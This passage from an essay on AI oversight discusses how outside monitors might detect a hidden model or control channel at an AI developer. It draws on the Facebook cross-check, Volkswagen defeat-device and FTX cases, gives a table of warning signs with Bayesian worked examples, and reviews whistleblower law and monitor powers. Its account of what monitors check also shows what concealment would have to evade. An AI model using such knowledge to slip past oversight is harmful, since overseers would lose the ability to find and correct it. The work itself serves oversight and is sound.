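The commitment problem would be harder to solve if several countries built advanced AI together. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium to develop the most advanced AI. Its member states would support it collectively, share the benefits and prohibit such work everywhere else. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis deliberately leave aside whether this is politically feasible and what rules would enforce the ban. A suspicious member would ask about these first, because a country that closed its own laboratories would lose a great deal if another member secretly kept one open.

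Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought suggest a less exclusive model, Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global communications satellite system. Countries invested in it jointly, and their votes depended largely on how much they invested. The United States began with a majority, but its share later fell below half. MacAskill and Hadshar regard Intelsat as proof that countries can jointly run a project of great commercial and strategic importance, to the benefit of the United States and its allies.

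Votes would settle who makes decisions about a shared AI model, but they would not stop the country that hosts the computers from copying it. The members could encrypt the model and divide the key among themselves, so that none of them could run it alone. But anyone who had access to the model before encryption could have kept an unencrypted copy.

Intelsat's permanent agreement dealt with part of this problem by letting members operate separate satellites for national security, so they had no need to keep this reserve hidden. Other members would find a similar exception for AI much harder to accept, because a separate military model could probably do everything the shared one could.

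## Signs that could warn outside monitors in time

Defectors told UN observers in Angola about a hidden army, but the observers could not confirm the reports before the war resumed. Companies have also hidden things from their overseers. In three well-known cases, official documents record how the truth came out and how long outsiders took to act on it.

### Facebook's protected accounts

Facebook created the Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that began taking cases in October 2020, to review its decisions about which posts to remove. Facebook normally removed a post once it found that the post broke its rules. If the author was on a *cross-check* list, the post stayed up while other staff reviewed it again, and it could go through as many as five reviews before Facebook acted. The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program* gives an average wait of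 more than five days and a longest wait of 222 days.

Facebook had described cross-check in a 2018 post after an earlier leak, so the programme was not entirely secret. But Facebook did not mention it when asking the Oversight Board to rule on the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts, even though the referral included a question about political leaders. According to the Board's *transparency reports Q4 2020, Q1 & Q2 2021*, Facebook mentioned cross-check only when the Board asked whether Trump's account had gone through the ordinary process. In May 2021 the Board recommended that Facebook report the programme's error rates. Facebook declined, saying it could not measure them for the "small number of decisions" involved.

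That September The Wall Street Journal published internal documents from a former employee, Frances Haugen, and reported that the programme had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. By then the Board had been working for eleven months without knowing the programme's size, though it had raised the subject four months earlier. The Board publicly demanded an explanation on 21 September and got a briefing the next day. It did not issue its full recommendations until December 2022.

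Facebook admitted that the phrase "small number" could mislead. The Board, for its part, had never asked how many accounts were on the lists.

Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* describes the programme as a way to avoid removing posts by mistake. At the time of the Oversight Board's review, Meta, Facebook's parent company, was trying to enforce its rules about 100 million times a day, so even 99% accuracy would have meant a million daily errors. The Board accepted that mistaken removals were a real problem but found that the cross-check lists mainly protected people who mattered to Meta's business.

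One of the Board's own cases contained a clue. Al Jazeera's page, which was on a list, could keep a news post up under an exception to the rules, but Facebook removed the same post when an ordinary user shared it. This one contradiction could easily have been one of the million errors, and the Board would have needed many more such pairs to tell whether it was.

The later review also found exemptions outside cross-check, which Meta called "technical corrections". They automatically blocked certain penalties for certain accounts about a thousand times a day. Different teams had added them separately, so some accounts ended up exempt from a wide range of rules without anyone deciding they should be. If Meta's explanation is right, this was an accident, but it would have looked exactly like favouritism to an outsider who found it.

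The Board had trouble finding out who benefited, even during a review that Meta had requested. It asked repeatedly for the main list and, after almost five months, received a version without names. A quarter of the Instagram accounts on it also had no country, language or category.

### Volkswagen's test software

American regulators approved new cars after measuring their exhaust in a laboratory, where each car was run on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. For about seven years, starting with the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that could recognise this test. According to the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of 18 September 2015, the software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. It ran the pollution controls fully during a test, but on the road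 it let the cars emit up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides.

Researchers found the first sign of Volkswagen's emissions fraud without looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads, and the university published the results in May 2014. The two Volkswagens were far over the limit. The third car, a BMW, generally met it, so road conditions alone could not explain the Volkswagen readings.

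The regulators took another 16 months to act formally. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it recalled the cars for a repair. California's regulator tested repaired cars and found little improvement, then checked the company's other explanations and found that none fitted. Both regulators made clear that they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company could explain the readings.

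In August 2015 a Volkswagen employee told Californian officials, against his superiors' instructions, that the cars behaved differently in tests. Volkswagen formally admitted to the software two weeks later. The employee's disclosure is in the statement of facts that the company accepted when it pleaded guilty in 2017.

The regulators got this admission without finding the software themselves. They had a measurement the company could not explain, and they controlled an approval it needed.

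### FTX and its favoured customer

Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and also owned a trading firm, Alameda Research. When ordinary customers' losses grew too large, FTX automatically sold their holdings to cover them. In July 2019 an FTX executive changed the code so that Alameda's account could go below zero. That same day, Bankman-Fried wrote publicly that Alameda's account was just like everyone else's. Alameda was also exempt from the automatic sales and eventually had a $65 billion credit line, according to evidence at Bankman-Fried's 2023 trial.

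FTX had some outside oversight. Two accounting firms audited parts of the group, and the Bahamian securities regulator had registered a subsidiary. Alameda's exemption still lasted more than three years. Most outsiders saw the first sign of trouble on 2 November 2022, when the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of a token that FTX had created. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, the Bahamian regulator froze the subsidiary's assets on 10 November, and the group filed for bankruptcy the next day with about $8 billion of customers' money missing.

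John J. Ray III, who took over as FTX's chief executive to manage its bankruptcy, told the court within a week that Alameda had been secretly exempt from parts of the exchange's liquidation process. He could establish this quickly because he had the code and didn't have to negotiate with anyone.

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that staff at LedgerX, a derivatives exchange FTX had bought, found the exemption in the code months before FTX collapsed. One of them raised it internally and later lost her job.

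### The cases nobody found

These arrangements came to light through a leak, a collapse and research done for another purpose, not through the overseers' ordinary checks. The Oversight Board did come close to uncovering one when it asked how Facebook had handled Trump's account.

Any such list omits arrangements that stayed hidden. The durations it gives are probably too short, because an arrangement that is still running in secret has no end date and no entry. The omission also makes the warning signs look more reliable than they are. If every discovered case involved a nervous employee, nervous employees may be common in hidden arrangements, or outsiders may rarely discover the arrangements without them.

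All three arrangements were also large, involving millions of accounts, hundreds of thousands of cars or billions of dollars, so outsiders had many chances to discover them by accident. But an executive's private copy of a model might affect nobody outside his office.

### What to look for at an AI developer

With those reservations, the cases suggest several signs that a monitor at an AI company could watch for. Each sign has a common innocent explanation, so the table gives a check that would help the monitor tell whether that explanation applies.

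| Sign | Innocent explanation | Check that would separate the two |
|---|---|---|
| **Records that disagree**, such as a model named in a deployment log but missing from the company's list | Codenames, clerical errors, or lists made on different dates | Trace a few entries, chosen by the monitor, back to the stored weights and the person who created them |
| **Capabilities or computing use that the declared models do not explain** | A better method, failed experiments, or heavy customer demand | Ask staff to reproduce the result with a declared model while the monitor watches, or re-run a sample of the declared jobs |
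| **Approvals that exempt named people** from logging, review or limits on use | Emergency work, legal duties, or research that needs a model without safeguards | See whether the exemption passes to the next person in the job, when it expires, and what its holder used it for |
| **Access that narrows after a specific question** | Trade secrets, legal advice, or a shortage of staff to help | Find out when the company drafted the restriction, and offer to have a third party inspect the material |
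| **Staff who are afraid to speak** | A leak investigation, unclear rules, or worry about layoffs | Interview a random sample in confidence, including people who have left, and ask whether the fear concerns one subject or all outside contact |

The easiest check is probably whether an exemption belongs to a role or to a particular person. An on-call engineer may well need to bypass a control, but whoever is on call the following week will need the same exemption. If an exemption follows one executive when he changes jobs, operational need doesn't explain it very well. Alameda's exemption would have failed this check immediately, because no other trading firm could get the same terms by doing the same work.

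Records will disagree very often, mostly for mundane reasons, such as the mismatches that Anthropic's separate codenames for METR could cause. A monitor should expect to resolve dozens of these disagreements, and should worry about one that remains after the company has had several chances to explain it. Volkswagen's emissions readings became much more incriminating over 16 months as the company's explanations failed one after another.

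Unexplained computing use can reveal only large channels, because compute accounting cannot detect a copy of a model running on a few chips. Unexplained capabilities may be a better sign. If an executive regularly produces work that no declared model can produce and that none of his staff remember doing, it is hard to explain that work as an efficiency gain.

Narrowed access is the most ambiguous of the five signs because developers already routinely negotiate limits on access, so its timing matters. If a company let evaluators read deployment logs for two months and stopped on the day they asked about one server, it should explain why.

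### How much a sign should count

Monitors usually decide how worried to be about a sign by using its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more often the sign appears when a hidden channel exists than when none does.

Suppose, in an invented example, that a monitor initially sees a 5% chance that a company has a hidden channel. The company then narrows the monitor's access after a specific question, which happens at 60% of companies with a hidden channel and 20% of those without one. The likelihood ratio is 3. Later the monitor learns that staff are afraid to speak, which is true at 40% of companies with a channel and 5% of the others, for a ratio of 8.

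It is easiest to follow with 2,000 imaginary audits:

| | Companies with a hidden channel | Companies without one | Share with a channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All audits** | 100 | 1,900 | 5% |
| **Access narrowed** | 60 | 380 | 14% |
| **Access narrowed and staff afraid** | 24 | 19 | 56% |

The odds that a company has an undisclosed control channel start at 1 to 19, rise to 3 to 19 after narrowed access, and reach 24 to 19 after the second sign. After narrowed access alone, roughly six in seven of the suspected companies are still honest, so a monitor who made a public accusation then would usually be wrong. After both signs, the chance that an accusation would be right is close to even.

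But only 24 of the 100 companies with a hidden channel show both signs. A monitor who waited for both would miss the other 76, including 36 where access had narrowed but the staff seemed relaxed. It therefore makes sense to act after one sign, provided that an honest company could tolerate the action.

The rates in such a calculation are hard to know. The 60% would have to come from past cases, and only the discovered ones can be counted. If the true figure were 40%, narrowed access would raise the suspicion from 5% to only about 10%.

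The jump from 14% to 56% also depends on the two signs being independent, so that once we know whether a channel exists, seeing one sign doesn't make the other more likely. This will often be false. Suppose a newspaper prints a company's secrets. The company opens a leak investigation and restricts outsiders' access for a while, and its staff become afraid to talk to anyone. The leak has then produced both signs, even though it had nothing to do with a hidden channel.

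To allow for this, the monitor has to estimate how often staff are afraid only among companies where access has already narrowed. If staff are afraid at 50% of those with a hidden channel and 20% of the rest, the second likelihood ratio falls from 8 to 2.5, and the monitor's suspicion rises to about 28% instead of 56%. If staff were afraid whenever access narrowed, the suspicion would stay at 14%.

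A monitor can reduce the risk of false alarms by looking for signs that would each need a separate innocent explanation. For example, a leak investigation could explain why staff are afraid to talk and access is restricted, but not why a data centre is using more electricity. Two signs from different sources, such as a cloud provider's bill and an interview with a former employee, are usually stronger evidence than two from the same meeting.

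### What protects the people who know

In two of the three cases, employees knew long before outsiders did, and in the Volkswagen case an employee's disclosure helped end the deception. An AI developer's staff could also warn outside monitors if it is safe for them to do so.

In June 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough. Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* (2024) quotes their main legal complaint, that this protection covers illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them broke no law. Broad confidentiality agreements also prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies. They accepted that staff should first use a confidential channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body,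 if such a channel existed.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits AI developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

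The engineer in an earlier example, who set up an odd server for a senior executive, may well not qualify for the act's special protection, which is for employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The danger he reports has to be catastrophic, which the act defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A private copy of a model might never cause harm close to that scale. He would have a stronger claim to protection if the server made one of the company's published statements about its safety practices false, since that could breach the act. California's general whistleblower law covers employees in any job, but only when they report suspected violations of the law.

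The act does not list embedded evaluators as recipients, so if the engineer took his concern to METR or Apollo Research, he would be relying on his employer's policies.

European law protects more people, including contractors and former staff. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act, but it is unclear how far it would help someone working in San Francisco. The reporter also needs a breach to report, and the act may not cover in-house research at all.

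### The dismissals at OpenAI

In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood Research while they investigated the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation.

The fullest account of the events is a Wall Street Journal report, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September the news site The Information published design details of OpenAI's newest model. OpenAI opened a leak investigation and suspected that the information had reached Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood, whom METR had contracted to help with its inquiry. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal.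 A week later OpenAI called the researchers into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three had described publicly. They said the company had never fired anyone for raising concerns and would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI also told NPR that each researcher had violated policy more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

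The three researchers say that these were pretexts and that they never shared confidential information outside the company. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026) reproduces a post in which Korbak says he was told verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing. He pointed out that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt. The researchers' open letter, as reported in Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, adds that he removed sensitive details before sharing material.

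Wang says OpenAI told her it fired her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She had once needed the inbox for work, and nearly a year earlier she had asked the company to remove her access, but it did not. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and, she says, reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem but did not say publicly what was.

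Outsiders cannot settle this. OpenAI may have evidence about former employees that it cannot fairly publish. Disappearing messages are, as Korbak says, basic security practice in Silicon Valley, but they also make an innocent conversation impossible to verify afterwards. OpenAI could resolve much of the doubt by giving the three its reasons in writing and letting someone independent examine the evidence.

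One of the researchers' predictions, that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to drop METR, has not come true so far. OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators in November. Nothing in either account suggests a hidden control channel. The dispute was over trade secrets and who may discuss them with whom.

The effect on other staff may last longer. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. OpenAI denied that it punished anyone for speaking up, but employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it.

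This also makes staff fear a weaker sign of a hidden channel. Before the firings, a monitor at OpenAI might have used the earlier figures, a 40% chance of fear with a hidden channel and 5% without one. Fear alone would have raised the estimated chance of a hidden channel from 5% to about 30%. If the chance of fear is now 70% with a hidden channel and 60% without one, fear raises that estimate from 5% to only about 6%. The monitor has probably lost some tips as well.

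Clear rules would help to restore both. The open letter asked OpenAI to say exactly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, in the newsletter thezvi, calls this an important early test of whether the company means what it says about open discussion. Anthropic has a better starting point. When it gave METR's staff employee-like access, it told its own employees to share information with them except in listed categories, such as the design of its models. Employees under that rule can tell what they are allowed to share.

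### What a monitor should be able to do

An outside monitor who sees a warning sign can usually only ask the developer about it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that organisations like METR still get access at the companies' discretion, unlike independent bank examiners. An examiner of an American national bank has a legal right to examine all its affairs and question its officers under oath, whether or not anything seems wrong.

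AI monitors could have similar rights that grow with the evidence. The percentages here come from the invented example and are only a rough guide:

| Suspicion | What the monitor should be entitled to do |
|---|---|
| **No particular sign (about 5%)** | Choose servers and records to inspect at random, interview any employee without a manager present, and see a full list of exemptions from logging and review |
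| **One sign (about 15%)** | Order the company to preserve relevant records, get a signed answer from a named officer within days, and inspect the original logs |
| **Two or more independent signs (about 50%)** | Enter data centres without notice, obtain records from chip suppliers and cloud providers, have exemptions suspended, and inform the regulator |
| **Direct evidence of a channel (above 90%)** | Ask the regulator or a court to stop use of the system, and publish the finding once the evidence is secure |

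The order to preserve records should come early, ideally before the company knows what is being investigated. Volkswagen's statement of facts describes employees deleting thousands of documents as the inquiry advanced. Preserving records is a small burden for an honest company, which matters because most companies under suspicion at that stage are honest.

Monitors can also ask for a signed answer from a named officer, which takes little effort. This might have helped the Oversight Board, which accepted the answer "a small number of decisions" without a figure or a name attached. If an officer at an AI company has to sign a statement that no model runs outside the logged systems, that officer has a strong reason to check.

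Unannounced entry is harder to justify. If a monitor enters when it is only around 50% confident, it will be wrong about half the time, and the company will have lost working hours and exposed trade secrets for nothing. Entry should therefore require approval from a judge or regulator, given quickly and without telling the company. The monitor should also keep unrelated secrets confidential and pay for any damage. If a senior executive is the subject, reports should go to board members who don't depend on that executive, or straight to the regulator if there are no such members.

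The monitor does not have to prove that a channel exists before doing any of this. The European Commission already has some of these powers, but no terms American developers have published so far let an embedded evaluator order a company to keep a log.

The regulators in the Volkswagen case could also withhold approval until the company explained a discrepancy, which made their other powers effective. An AI regulator could do the same with a model's release or continued in-house use. It would also need to set a deadline for its own decision, because a company with an honest explanation should not have to wait 16 months for the regulator to check it.
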